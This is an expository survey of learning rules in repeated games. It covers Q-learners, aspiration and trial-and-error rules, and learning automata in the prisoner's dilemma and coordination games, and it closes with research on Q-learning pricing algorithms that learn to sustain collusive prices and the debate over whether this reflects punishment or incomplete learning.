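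Two Q-learners can learn to take turns. In *Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners* (2019), they always did so when both chose simultaneously, provided that γ was above 0.995, the learning rate was below 0.5 and they played more than 100,000 episodes. People needed only about 25 rounds. Loss aversion helped the Q-learners learn to take turns faster. When the Q-learners could instead watch each other move before committing, those without loss aversion learned to put off the decision by endlessly switching actions, and at γ = 0.99 turn-taking disappeared.

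A relative of the aspiration rule can also produce real alternation. *How individuals learn to take turns* describes a generalized win-stay, lose-shift rule for choosing between two routes. Its players learn a probability of changing routes that depends on their last choice and how many players took each route. In a simulation of 300 rounds, two such players came to alternate much as people did in experiments. They needed a little randomness to discover the pattern and synchronize, but had to behave almost deterministically to maintain it. They used more than minimal information, since the number of players on each route reveals what the other player did.

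## Efficient outcomes in other games and with noisy payoffs

The theorems on coordination games and equal shares apply when the players largely agree about which outcomes are good, so they don't cover many other games, including the prisoner's dilemma used as the running example. A family of related rules has guarantees for almost all finite games, though the guaranteed outcome is not always efficient. A player using one of these rules stores a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and usually a mood. The benchmark payoff works like an aspiration level, but it stays constant until the player replaces it.

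Under the simplest rule in the family, players have no moods. Each player tries a different action with a small probability ε and adopts it only if their payoff rises. Young (2008), in *Learning by Trial and Error*, recounts an earlier proof that such players spend most of their time at a pure Nash equilibrium, where nobody randomizes, if the game is weakly acyclic, as the prisoner's dilemma is. In a weakly acyclic game, players can get from any combination of actions to a pure Nash equilibrium through a series of best replies, one player at a time.

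In other games, these players can cycle between outcomes. Suppose two players each choose heads, tails or exit. If neither exits, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 2 when their choices match, and the reverse when they don't. If both exit, each gets 1, and if only one exits, both get nothing. The only pure Nash equilibrium is for both to exit. Players who start with heads or tails never reach it, because the player getting 2 can gain only by switching to the other side of the coin.

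### Young's four moods

Young's rule adds moods so that players can escape such cycles. A content player occasionally experiments, and a discontent one chooses at random. The other two moods, hopeful and watchful, make a player wait one more round before reacting to a change that another player caused.

| Mood | Action | Payoff above benchmark | Payoff equal to benchmark | Payoff below benchmark |
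|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content, not experimenting | Benchmark action | Becomes hopeful | Stays content | Becomes watchful |
| Content, experimenting | Another action | Adopts the new action and payoff as benchmarks | Keeps the old benchmarks | Keeps the old benchmarks |
| Hopeful | Benchmark action | Becomes content, with the new payoff as benchmark | Becomes content | Becomes watchful |
| Watchful | Benchmark action | Becomes hopeful | Becomes content | Becomes discontent |

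In each round, a discontent player has some chance of becoming content with the action it just played and the payoff it just received. This chance may depend on the payoff, but it is bounded away from 0 and 1.

Suppose two content players are cooperating in the running prisoner's dilemma, and player 1 experiments with defection. Its payoff rises from 3 to 4, so it adopts defection. Player 2 gets 0, becomes watchful, gets 0 again and becomes discontent. When player 2 then tries defection, player 1's payoff falls to 1, and player 1 may soon become discontent too.

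If the players have settled on mutual defection instead, a single experiment has no lasting effect. The player who tries cooperation gets 0 and goes back to defecting. Its partner gets 4 and becomes hopeful, but gets 1 in the next round and is content again. To disturb mutual defection, both players must experiment at once, or one of them must experiment twice in a row. At ε = 0.01, cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average and mutual defection lasts over 3,000.

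Young proves that if ε is small enough, the players spend almost all their time at pure Nash equilibria, provided that the game has one and is interdependent. (The working paper puts the share of time at 1 − ε or more. This can't be exact in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players who each experiment with probability ε depart from mutual defection in about 2ε of rounds, but the share does approach one.)

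A game is interdependent if, whatever the players' current actions, any group that excludes at least one player can change an excluded player's payoff by changing its own actions. This holds in every game where no player gets the same payoff from two different outcomes.

The proof uses interdependence to spread discontent. If the discontent players can lower another player's payoff, they may by chance do so for two rounds, which makes that player discontent as well. If they can only raise it, they may do that for two rounds, which raises the player's expectations, and then go back to their old actions. Once all players are discontent, they can play an equilibrium by chance.

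Without interdependence, a player may never have a reason to change actions. In Young's three-player example, one player always gets the same payoff but determines which of two games the other two play. If that player is content with an action that selects the game without a pure equilibrium, the other two will never find the equilibrium in the other game. Young's theorem doesn't need interdependence when there are only two players.

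But a Nash equilibrium may be a poor outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, the theorem guarantees mutual defection, whereas Karandikar and colleagues' aspiration learners mostly cooperate. In the game with coins, players who circle forever average 2.5 each, while Young's players mostly exit and get 1.

### Selecting the highest total payoff

Two later rules make acceptance depend on payoffs, so that players settle more easily on better outcomes. *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games* (Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret, 2025) describes both rules and develops them further. Payoffs must lie between 0 and 1, so in the running game we can divide them all by 4.

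Pradelski and Young (2012) kept the four moods. When an experiment succeeds, a content player adopts the new action with probability ε^G, where G is smaller for larger gains. A discontent player accepts its current action with probability ε^F, where F is smaller for higher payoffs. *Distributed Power Allocation with SINR Constraints Using Trial and Error Learning* (2012) applies this kind of rule to radio transmitters choosing their transmission power.

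In interdependent games, players following this rule spend most of their time at the pure Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff. A single experiment still can't dislodge an equilibrium, and discontent players are more likely to accept one with a high total payoff. If the game has no pure equilibrium, the rule favours outcomes with a high total payoff in which no player could gain much by deviating.

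Marden, Young and Pao (2014) removed the hopeful and watchful moods. A discontent player that receives payoff u accepts its action with probability ε^(1−u). A content player reconsiders whenever it experiments or its payoff differs from the benchmark. It accepts the new action and payoff with the same probability ε^(1−u) and otherwise becomes discontent, even if its payoff has risen.

The table gives the chance that a discontent player accepts each payoff in the running game at ε = 0.01. For Pradelski and Young's rule, F = 0.2 − 0.1u is one permissible choice.

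| Payoff | Rescaled payoff u | Pradelski and Young | Marden, Young and Pao |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 45% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 56% | 32% |
| 4 | 1 | 63% | 100% |

Pradelski and Young's players still end up defecting, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium. With G = 0.4 − 0.2 × gain, a cooperator who tries defection adopts it 20% of the time, which is enough to break up cooperation regularly.

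Under Marden, Young and Pao's rule, n discontent players all accept an outcome in the same round with probability ε^(n−W), where W is the total of their rescaled payoffs. For two players at ε = 0.01, this probability is 10% for mutual cooperation, 1% when only one player defects and 0.1% for mutual defection. Players can also accept one after the other. When both ways are included, two discontent players settle on mutual cooperation about 77% of the time at ε = 0.01 and 94% at ε = 0.001.

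A single experiment can disrupt any outcome, whether or not it is an equilibrium, so no outcome is harder to leave than another. As ε goes to zero, the players spend almost all their time at the outcome with the highest total payoff, again if the game is interdependent.

The next table compares the three rules in three games: the running prisoner's dilemma, a version of it where a lone defector gets 7 instead of 4, and the stag hunt from the discussion of coordination games, where each player gets 4 at (A, A) and 3 at (B, B).

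| Rule | Running prisoner's dilemma | Lone defector gets 7 | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Mutual defection | Mutual defection | (A, A) or (B, B) |
| Pradelski and Young | Mutual defection | Mutual defection | (A, A) |
| Marden, Young and Pao | Mutual cooperation | One player defects, the other cooperates | (A, A) |

### Why the highest total can be unfair

When a lone defector gets 7 and the exploited cooperator gets nothing, their total payoff is higher than the 6 produced by mutual cooperation. Marden, Young and Pao's rule then favours this unequal outcome, although the exploited player could guarantee itself 1 by defecting.

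Because the game is symmetric, each player is the exploiter half the time in the long run, and both average about 3.5. But the turns are extremely long because content players experiment only with probability ε^c, where c is at least the number of players. At ε = 0.001 and c = 2, two players together experiment about once in 500,000 rounds.

In asymmetric games, even the long-run average payoffs can be unequal. Suppose that matching on A gives player 1 a payoff of 5 and player 2 a payoff of 1, matching on B gives them 3 and 2, and a mismatch gives both 0. The total payoff is higher on A, so the players match on A almost all the time and player 2 gets 1.

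This result also depends on how the payoffs are scaled. If both players divide their payoffs by 5, A has the higher total. If each divides by its own highest payoff, A gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and B gives 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, so the players mostly choose B. Players with minimal information can't compare payoffs to agree on a common scale, so someone else has to choose it.

*Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria* (2015) uses the same acceptance probability but has players choose how to respond to a shared random signal. If their available responses allow it, they mostly play the coarse correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff. This is a joint pattern of play in which no player would gain by committing to one action in advance. A signal could let two radio users alternate, but it wouldn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because any player who cooperates in a pattern would gain by committing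 to defection.

### Average testing

Arieli and Babichenko (2012), in *Average Testing and Pareto Efficiency*, proved a result about average payoffs that doesn't require rare experiments. In their model, a player keeps its current strategy if the payoff exceeds the player's average past payoff by at least a small margin, and otherwise picks a strategy at random. As in Cho and Matsui's model, the average changes more slowly over time.

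Suppose the margin is 0.1 and both players in the running prisoner's dilemma example have averaged 2. If they find mutual cooperation, they keep it until their averages reach 2.9. Then the cooperative payoff of 3 is no longer enough, and they start searching again. While searching they earn much less than 2.9, so their averages fall until mutual cooperation is good enough again. The players never settle permanently, but their averages stay close to 2.9.

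For the general result, each player chooses a block of k actions at a time and judges the block by its average payoff. Blocks let the players find compromises that a single pair of actions can't provide. For example, if the players' average payoffs are 3.3 and 1.5, no single outcome pays both of them enough more. But in a block of five rounds, they could both cooperate in three rounds and have only player 1 defect in the other two, which gives them averages of 3.4 and 1.8.

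Arieli and Babichenko show that in generic two-player games, if the blocks are long enough, the pair of average payoffs converges with probability one to within a distance of three times the margin from the efficient boundary. This is stronger than a guarantee about shares of time as ε goes to zero, but it doesn't determine how the players divide the gains. In the example, the block that satisfies both players sustains a very unequal division.

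Random search among blocks can also be slow. Two players with two actions each have 1,024 possible pairs of five-round blocks, but about a trillion pairs of 20-round blocks.

### When payoffs are noisy

All the mood rules depend on a player recognizing that its payoff hasn't changed. Suppose two of Young's players are content with mutual cooperation, but each measures its payoff of 3 with a random error of up to 0.1 in either direction. The measurement almost never equals the benchmark. About half the time it is lower, and two low measurements in a row make a player discontent. This takes about six rounds on average, or fewer if high measurements have raised the benchmark, even though neither player has changed its action.

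Taupin and colleagues adapt the rule so that every player repeats its action for a block of rounds and then uses the average payoff. They also divide the payoff range into bins and treat a payoff as changed only if it has moved by at least two bins. With long enough blocks and suitable bins, the players favour approximately the same outcomes as they would without noise, but they can't distinguish outcomes whose total payoffs are very close.

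The blocks may have to be long. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that about 500 rounds are enough to bring the chance that an average is off by 0.1 or more below one in ten thousand. The same guarantee for errors of 0.05 or more takes about 2,000 rounds.

The players also have to start and finish their blocks together. If one player changes action halfway through another's block, the second player's average mixes payoffs from two different situations. *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games* points out that, in an earlier benchmark rule that uses such blocks, long blocks also make players slow to respond when the game itself changes.

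Taupin and colleagues' rule also differs from Pradelski and Young's in that a player who gets the highest possible payoff stops experimenting. Without noise, if some outcome gives everybody the highest payoff, interdependent players reach such an outcome with probability one and stay there. But they have to know the highest possible payoff, which is more than minimal information.

### Learning automata with aspirations

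Chasparis (2018), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata*, instead builds on a learner that changes its action probabilities gradually. A perturbed learning automaton stores a probability for each action and usually chooses according to these probabilities, but trembles with probability δ and picks an action at random. It then raises the probability p of the action it has just used:

p ← p + ℓφ(1 − p),

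where ℓ is the learning rate and φ is the strength of reinforcement. The probabilities of the other actions shrink in proportion. All payoffs must be positive, and in the original automaton φ is simply the payoff.

Chasparis's version adds an aspiration level ρ, which follows payoffs as usual and weakens the reinforcement after a disappointment. In the form used in 2025,

- φ = payoff, if the payoff is at least ρ;
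- φ = payoff − c × (ρ − payoff), or h if that is larger, if the payoff falls short.

As before, c sets how strongly disappointment matters, and h is now a small minimum reinforcement. With ℓ = 0.06, c = 30 and h = 0.04, a satisfactory payoff of 4 raises the action's probability from 0.5 to 0.62. If the player had aspired to 5, the same payoff would raise it only to 0.5012.

Unlike a Bush–Mosteller learner, this automaton never makes an action less likely in response to a disappointing payoff, which protects it from noise. If a measurement error makes a good payoff look disappointing, the automaton only reinforces the action less than usual, whereas a player using the basic aspiration rule may abandon it at once.

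The 2018 theorem covers coordination games without noise. It uses the definition of these games that Chasparis had introduced for learning automata, and adds the condition that in every Nash equilibrium some player could make everyone worse off. If some Nash equilibria give every player a higher payoff than all the others do, the players spend almost all their time at these equilibria as δ and h go to zero. The aspiration moves faster than the action probabilities in this version but more slowly than them in the later ones, because Chasparis wants players to remember past payoffs for longer and so have more time to explore.

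Two papers from November 2025 add noise to the payoffs. One, by Chasparis, covers any game with positive payoffs, if the noise is bounded and small enough. As trembles become rare, the learning process again reduces to a finite chain, but the theorem doesn't determine which of the chain's states are common.

*Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (Chasparis, 2025) studies weakly acyclic games in which leaving a pure Nash equilibrium for an outcome that isn't one always lowers the player's payoff. It shows that play concentrates on pure Nash equilibria when the step sizes and h are small. The theorem allows play to be some distance from these equilibria, and the noise has to shrink along with that distance, so the result is not guaranteed for noise of any given size.

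These learners therefore defect in the prisoner's dilemma. (We can add 1 to every payoff in the running game to make them all positive.) If player 1 begins defecting while player 2 cooperates, player 2 is disappointed but doesn't retaliate, because disappointment never pushes it away from cooperation, so player 1 can get used to defecting. When player 2 later trembles and tries defection, its payoff rises and it may switch too. The feature that protects these players from noise also removes the reaction that restores cooperation between ordinary aspiration learners.

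When a game has several pure equilibria, Chasparis compares the paths of improving moves that lead to them. Each move has a weight inversely proportional to the moving player's payoff after the move, and the theorem selects the equilibria with the lowest-weight paths. In the earlier stag hunt with 1 added to every payoff, a player who moves from a mismatch to (A, A) gets 5, so the move has weight 1/5. A move to (B, B) has weight 1/4, so the theorem selects (A, A).

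These costs call for caution because they approximate a player's chance of switching by its chance of using the new action in an unbroken run. At ℓ = 0.01 and a payoff of 5, the chance of such a run is about one in eight trillion, but a player can lapse a few times and still switch. After the tremble, the new action has a probability of 0.05, which rises on average because the new action has a higher payoff than the old one. The player therefore has at least a 5% chance of eventually switching. Improving moves are still much easier than harmful ones, which supports the conclusion that play stays at Nash equilibria, but the conclusion about which equilibrium is selected is less secure.

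The simulations support the choice of (A, A). Chasparis ran this stag hunt ten times at each of several run lengths, with ℓ = 0.06 and δ = 0.04, both with and without noise. Without aspirations, the players seldom reached (A, A). With aspirations, the share of time they spent there approached one as the runs got longer. They often reached (A, A) early, but the share took much longer to approach one because it also counted the time they had spent elsewhere.

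### How Q-learning averages noise

Each of a Q-learner's estimates is an average, so it doesn't need blocks or moods to deal with measurement errors. If an action's true payoff is constant and the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the estimate settles at √(α/(2 − α)) times that of a single measurement. This factor is one third at α = 0.2 and about 7% at α = 0.01.

An aspiration level with step size β averages noise in the same way, but the aspiration learner compares this average with its latest payoff, which still contains all the noise. By contrast, when two Q-learners cooperate with estimates of 3 for cooperation and 1 for defection, an error of 0.1 does not change which action looks better.

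However, averaging also makes a Q-learner slow to respond to real changes. At α = 0.01, a Q-learner whose cooperating partner starts defecting would need about 110 rounds for its estimate of cooperation to fall from 3 to 1. It can't tell from one low payoff whether its partner has defected or the measurement was wrong. Smoothing out noise therefore doesn't by itself lead to an efficient outcome, and the usual guarantee that Q-learning finds the best action does not hold when the other players are learning too.

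### How long it takes

Most of these theorems describe long-run behavior without giving the time needed to reach it. Marden, Young and Pao's rule requires experiments to be so rare that this time can be impractically long. With ten players, ε = 0.01 and c = 10, each content player experiments on average once in 10²⁰ rounds, so players who have settled on a poor outcome will in practice stay there. A larger ε makes them explore sooner but weakens their preference for the outcome with the highest total payoff.

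Chasparis describes a similar trade-off with learning automata. Smaller step sizes reduce unwanted changes of action but require longer runs, which Chasparis notes might be too long for engineering applications. One suggestion is to start with large steps and reduce them later. Taupin and colleagues likewise show that their players converge in a stronger sense if ε falls slowly enough during play.

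Some of the delay is unavoidable. In *How Long to Equilibrium?*, Hart and Mansour (2010) proved that when each player initially knows only its own payoffs, the time needed to reach a pure Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players. In *How Long to Pareto Efficiency?*, Babichenko (2014) proved a similar result for efficient outcomes. Both results concern the worst case and hold even when players can see one another's actions, so players with minimal information can't do better in general. Particular games, such as the six-node network, can be much easier.

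## Q-learning in the prisoner's dilemma and in price competition

A single Q-learner in a fixed environment eventually learns the best action in every state if it keeps trying all its actions and its exploration and step sizes fade suitably. Here, "fixed" means that an action taken in a given state always has the same chances of leading to each payoff and each next state. Suppose a memoryless Q-learner plays the running prisoner's dilemma against a partner who cooperates in 60% of rounds, whatever happens. Cooperation then yields 1.8 on average and defection 2.8, so the learner ends up defecting.

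A partner who is also learning doesn't cooperate at a constant rate. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, explain that each learner's problem keeps changing because its payoffs depend on other players who are also exploring and learning. No general theorem guarantees that the strategies of several Q-learners will converge or, if they do, that they will be best replies to one another.

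One reason is that a player's estimates can date from different times. Its estimate for cooperation may come mostly from rounds in which the partner also cooperated, and its estimate for defection from rounds in which the partner had already begun to defect. The player then compares 3 with 1, even though defecting against a cooperator yields 4.

### Cooperation without memory

In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza show how this error can keep two memoryless Q-learners cooperating most of the time. They call the mechanism spontaneous coupling.

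In the earlier example with α = 0.2 and γ = 0, five experiments raised player 1's estimate for defection to 3.02, just above its estimate of 3 for cooperation, so player 1 now defects by choice rather than as an experiment. If player 2 has made only three such experiments, its estimate for defection is 2.46.

| Round | Player 1, player 2 | Payoffs | Player 1's estimates afterwards (cooperate, defect) | Player 2's estimates afterwards (cooperate, defect) |
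|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect, cooperate | 4, 0 | 3.00, 3.22 | 2.40, 2.46 |
| 2 | Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 3.00, 2.77 | 2.40, 2.17 |
| 3 | Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3.00, 2.77 | 2.52, 2.17 |

Player 2 starts defecting after receiving 0 once for cooperating against a defector, and after one round of mutual defection both players return to cooperation. Player 1 never receives 0 for cooperating, so both players' estimates for cooperation still mostly reflect the time when both cooperated. Later experiments will raise the estimates for defection again, so the players go through cycles of irregular length.

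More exploration weakens this link, because players who experiment during mutual defection discover how badly cooperation does there. Banchio and Mantegazza analyse a game in which two players decide whether to invest in a shared pool that multiplies the contributions by g. With g = 1.5, this is the running prisoner's dilemma apart from the scale of the payoffs. For players who start with equal estimates and learn in very small steps, cooperation can persist only if the probability ε of choosing at random is below

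1 − √((2 − g)/g).

For the running game, this threshold is about 42%, far more exploration than Q-learners normally use. At ε = 0.1, the formulas imply that the players prefer cooperation about 97% of the time. Mutual defection is also stable below the threshold, and the starting estimates determine whether the players reach cooperation or defection.

If the players start with different estimates, the equations behave chaotically, but Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations still show coupling. They ran 100 simulations for each of 11 values of g, with α = 0.05, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, and the players learned to defect only in the simulations with low g.

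These cycles resemble the ones that aspiration learners go through after a lone defection, as Banchio and Mantegazza acknowledge.

The error disappears if a player updates its estimates for all actions at the same rate. One way is to calculate the other action's payoff after every round. Defection then always looks better by 1, and the player learns to defect. This requires more than minimal information. A player with only minimal information can instead divide its step size by the probability with which it chose the action, so that rare experiments count for more. A player that takes its less preferred action in 5% of rounds would give each such experiment 19 times the weight of an ordinary round.

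Banchio and Mantegazza prove that if a game has a dominant action, one that is best whatever the others do, players with equal rates learn it. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) extends this kind of result to a very general class of learners, which almost never end up with actions that repeated elimination of dominated actions would remove. In the prisoner's dilemma, better estimates of this kind reduce each player's payoff from about 3 to about 1.

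### What players with one round of memory can learn

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) studies Q-learners whose state is both players' actions in the last round. The players share one table of estimates, which each reads from its own point of view.

A policy gives an action for every state. It is a fixed point if a player who correctly estimates the values of all actions against a partner who uses that policy would choose the same policy. The thresholds in the table apply to the running game without exploration.

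| Policy | After mutual cooperation | After mutual defection | After only one player defected | Fixed point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | Yes, for any γ |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Yes, if γ > 1/3 |
| Pavlov | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Yes, if γ > 1/2 |
| Lose-shift | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | No |

To derive the condition for Pavlov, suppose both players have just cooperated and player 1 considers defecting once. It would get 4 now. In the next round both players would defect, since only one of them defected before, and player 1 would get 1. After mutual defection both return to cooperation. If player 1 doesn't defect, it gets 3 in each of these two rounds, and from the third round onwards its payoffs are the same either way. Cooperation is therefore better if

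3 + 3γ > 4 + γ, or γ > (4 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 0.5.

The general condition is that γ exceeds the gain from a lone defection divided by the loss from one round of mutual defection. Under grim trigger, the punishment lasts forever, so a lower γ is enough.

Always-defect, grim trigger and Pavlov are the only symmetric fixed points. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last action, isn't one. If the player has just cooperated, a tit-for-tat partner will cooperate next, whether or not it cooperated last time. The player therefore faces the same choice after mutual cooperation as after being exploited, but a player following tit-for-tat would cooperate in the first case and defect in the second.

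### From always-defect to Pavlov

The existence of a cooperative fixed point doesn't mean that learners will find it. Bertrand and colleagues prove that players who begin by always defecting can do so without any exploration, if their starting estimates lie in certain ranges. At γ = 0.6, defecting forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 in the running game and cooperating forever is worth 7.5. The theorem's ranges are:

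| Starting estimate | Required range | Same range per round | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating after mutual defection | 2.5 to 4.375 | 1 to 1.75 | 3 |
| Cooperating after mutual cooperation | 4.375 to 7.5 | 1.75 to 3 | 6 |

The players begin with always-defect, so in every state the estimate for defecting must start higher than the estimate for cooperating. The estimate for defecting after mutual defection must also be lower than the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation. In this example, the estimates for defecting are 4 after mutual defection and 7 after mutual cooperation, and α = 0.1.

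**From always-defect to lose-shift.** While both players keep defecting, only their estimate for defecting after mutual defection changes. It falls from 4 towards its true value of 2.5. After 27 rounds it drops below 3, the unchanged estimate for cooperating in the same state, and both players cooperate.

Under lose-shift, the players defect after mutual cooperation because their estimate for defecting is 7, while their estimate for continuing to cooperate is 6. They therefore alternate between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Defecting after mutual cooperation leads to a payoff of 1, so its estimate falls from 7 to 6.61, then 6.27, then 5.99. This is below 6, so after six rounds of alternation the players have moved from lose-shift to Pavlov.

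The players now cooperate in every round, and the estimate for cooperation rises from 6 towards 7.5. It stays above the estimate for defection, so they never switch away from Pavlov.

If the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection had started below its lower bound of 2.5, defection would never have looked worse than cooperation, and the players would have defected forever. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation had started below its lower bound of 4.375, they would have gone on alternating and averaged 2, because defecting in that state is worth 4.375 to players who alternate. The upper bound of 7.5 ensures that steady cooperation raises its own estimate. The time needed is proportional to 1/α, so halving the step size roughly doubles it.

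The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Bertrand and colleagues suggest taking starting values from a period of completely random play. In the running game at γ = 0.6, random play gives an estimate of 6.25 for defection and 5.25 for cooperation in every state. The estimate for cooperating after mutual defection is then higher than the theorem allows, but if we follow the updates with α = 0.1, the players still reach Pavlov after 24 rounds.

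### Exploration and neural networks

The second theorem allows the players to explore. If the exploration rate and α are small enough, then with probability as close to one as desired, the players reach "Pavlov or lose-shift" in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. The proof shows that the players probably explore too few times during these rounds to push the estimates off the path described above.

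This guarantee is weaker than the first. Players who follow lose-shift alternate between the good and the bad outcome, so they average only 2 per round. The theorem also covers only reaching a cooperative policy, not how long the players keep it while they continue to explore.

Exploration also makes Pavlov itself harder to sustain. In the running game at γ = 0.6, the equations for Pavlov's values imply that it stops being a fixed point when each player departs from its preferred action more than about 3.5% of the time. At γ = 0.95, the limit is about 11%.

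Bertrand and colleagues simulated 100 pairs for 2,000 rounds at each of several combinations of α and the exploration rate. Cooperation was more common when both were small, and no pair cooperated at an exploration rate of 0.2. Their game is more favorable to cooperation than the running example. A lone defector earns 0.2 more than under mutual cooperation, while mutual defection gives each player 1.6 less, so Pavlov requires only γ > 0.125, and they used γ = 0.6.

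They also replaced the table with a small neural network. It first trained for 500 rounds against a random opponent, which taught it to defect, and then played against itself while exploration fell from 50% to 1%. It reached Pavlov after about 6,000 rounds of training, though by a different path. It first learned to cooperate in the round after being exploited, and stopped doing so only at the end.

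### How much depends on the shared table

Bertrand and colleagues regard the shared table as the main limitation of their analysis, but their first theorem does not fully depend on it. Two players with separate tables but the same starting values would make the same choices and updates as long as neither explores, so their tables would stay equal.

Unequal starting values are a more serious problem. Suppose that player 2's estimate for defecting after mutual defection starts at 4.5 instead of 4. After 27 rounds player 1 tries cooperation while player 2 is still defecting. Player 1 gets 0, which lowers its estimate for cooperation, and player 2 gets 4, which raises its estimate for defection. A shared table prevents this because both players become ready to cooperate at the same time. Coordinating that timing is one of the main difficulties for independent learners.

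Independent learners can nevertheless cooperate. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) in which players with separate tables moved between several policies but on average mostly played Pavlov. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) adds that, in that work, random fluctuations in learning roughly doubled the frequency of cooperation compared with a smoothed version of the process. Luck helps the players escape a poor outcome, as it does in stochastic collusion among Bush–Mosteller learners. The 2026 paper also bounds the sets of starting values from which a relative of Q-learning reaches each equilibrium in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

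The theorems also require players to know each other's last action, which they can infer from their own payoffs in the running game but not in every game. However, *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* describes simulated sellers that learn to keep prices high while seeing only their own past prices. These sellers punish themselves after cutting their own prices.

### Optimistic values and high aspirations

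The path to Pavlov closely resembles that of an aspiration learner that starts with a high aspiration. Pazgal's players keep searching because early payoffs fall short of their aspirations, and Bertrand and colleagues' players leave mutual defection because it yields less than their estimate. In both cases, high expectations lead players to try other actions, as exploration would.

The Q-learners' estimates for cooperation, converted to payoffs per round, have to lie between 1 and 3. Constant aspirations also lead to mutual cooperation in this range.

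But an aspiration level falls after any disappointing payoff, while a Q-learner's estimate for an action falls only when the player uses that action, so the estimate for an untried action stays high. If an aspiration learner is stuck in mutual defection, its aspiration level may fall to the payoff of 1 before it has tried anything else. The Q-learners in the example would have tried cooperation eventually even if α had been much larger or smaller. Their optimism is also more specific, since it has to be moderate after mutual defection and higher after mutual cooperation.

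Aspiration learners that react strongly to every disappointment follow Pavlov (win-stay, lose-shift) from the start. Q-learners have to learn it by filling in a table of value estimates, and they can stop following it if later experience changes those estimates.

### Q-learners that set prices

Price competition resembles a prisoner's dilemma with many actions. Firms would earn more if they all charged high prices, but each can gain customers by undercutting the others. Calvano and colleagues simulated two firms selling similar products. Every round, each firm's algorithm chooses one of 15 prices, from slightly below the one-shot Nash equilibrium to slightly above the monopoly price, which maximizes the firms' joint profit. The state is the pair of prices from the last round, so each algorithm has its own table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates.

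The algorithms choose entirely at random at first, and their exploration rate then falls towards zero. Their starting Q-values are those of random play, as Bertrand and colleagues suggest. In the main simulations, γ is 0.95. A session ends when neither algorithm's preferred actions have changed for 100,000 rounds, and each setting has 1,000 sessions.

The researchers measure success by the profit gain,

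(profit − Nash profit)/(monopoly profit − Nash profit),

which is 0 under ordinary competition and 1 under monopoly pricing. Over 10,000 combinations of step size and exploration schedule, the average ranged from 70% to 90%. In the setting they examined most closely it was 85%. With three firms it fell to 64%, and with four to 56%.

Players without memory earned only slightly more than the gaps between the available prices would explain. Banchio and Mantegazza's mechanism, which needs no memory, therefore doesn't produce high profits in every design. The gain also dropped to 16% at γ = 0.35. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) found a similar pattern in 1,800 runs of a closely related model, where an index of collusion between the firms rose from 0.20 at γ = 0.1 to 0.65 at γ = 0.95.

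We would expect this if the algorithms keep prices high because they account for future reactions to price cuts. However, γ also affects how fast the estimates change. Calvano and colleagues point out that new payoffs carry a weight of about α(1 − γ) relative to old information, so the effect of γ can't be attributed to foresight alone.

To see how the algorithms react to a price cut, Calvano and colleagues let a pair finish learning and then forced one to cut its price for a single round. The other lowered its own price in the next round, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. In one common case, the rival lowered its price from 1.78 to about 1.54. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the deviating firm's discounted profit by 3–4% on average. The researchers concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts,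 although nobody had programmed them to do this and they had no way to communicate.

A typical pair needed 850,000 rounds to finish learning, though profits began to rise much earlier. When the researchers gave trained algorithms new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The gain recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time as the algorithms continued to update their estimates.

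### Punishment or incomplete learning?

Critics argue for a simpler explanation of the high prices, that the algorithms haven't learned that undercutting is profitable. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that shortsighted algorithms price competitively if they also update the estimates for prices they didn't choose. The same remedy works in Banchio and Mantegazza's model.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021) that the difference lies in how algorithms explore. If an algorithm explores only mechanically, for example because high starting values make it try each action in turn, its high prices may reflect a failure to learn. They maintain that algorithms with random exploration learn real collusive strategies. The starting values matter because, in their own 2020 results, algorithms with high values and no random exploration colluded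 almost perfectly.

Other critics question what the price response means. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and confirmed the main pattern, finding that a one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then switched learning off and tested the finished policies in other ways.

When one firm was forced to raise its price, its rival usually cut its own price in response, just as it did when undercut. Epivent and Lambin had found the same thing earlier. This doesn't rule out a punishment strategy, which may react to any departure from the usual prices, but punishing a rival for charging more serves no obvious purpose.

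The return to high prices is also weaker evidence of learned cooperation than it seems. With learning off, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of algorithms, every starting point eventually led to the same prices or the same cycle of prices, so prices would return after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found this in 92% of their sessions, but interpreted it as a sign that the algorithms had learned to restart cooperation.

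The 2020 paper argues that the response isn't just a drift back to a resting point. After a small price cut, both algorithms cut their prices further before raising them again, which makes sense as a punishment. But this isn't decisive either, because a table of 225 states doesn't have to lead back to the resting point by the shortest route.

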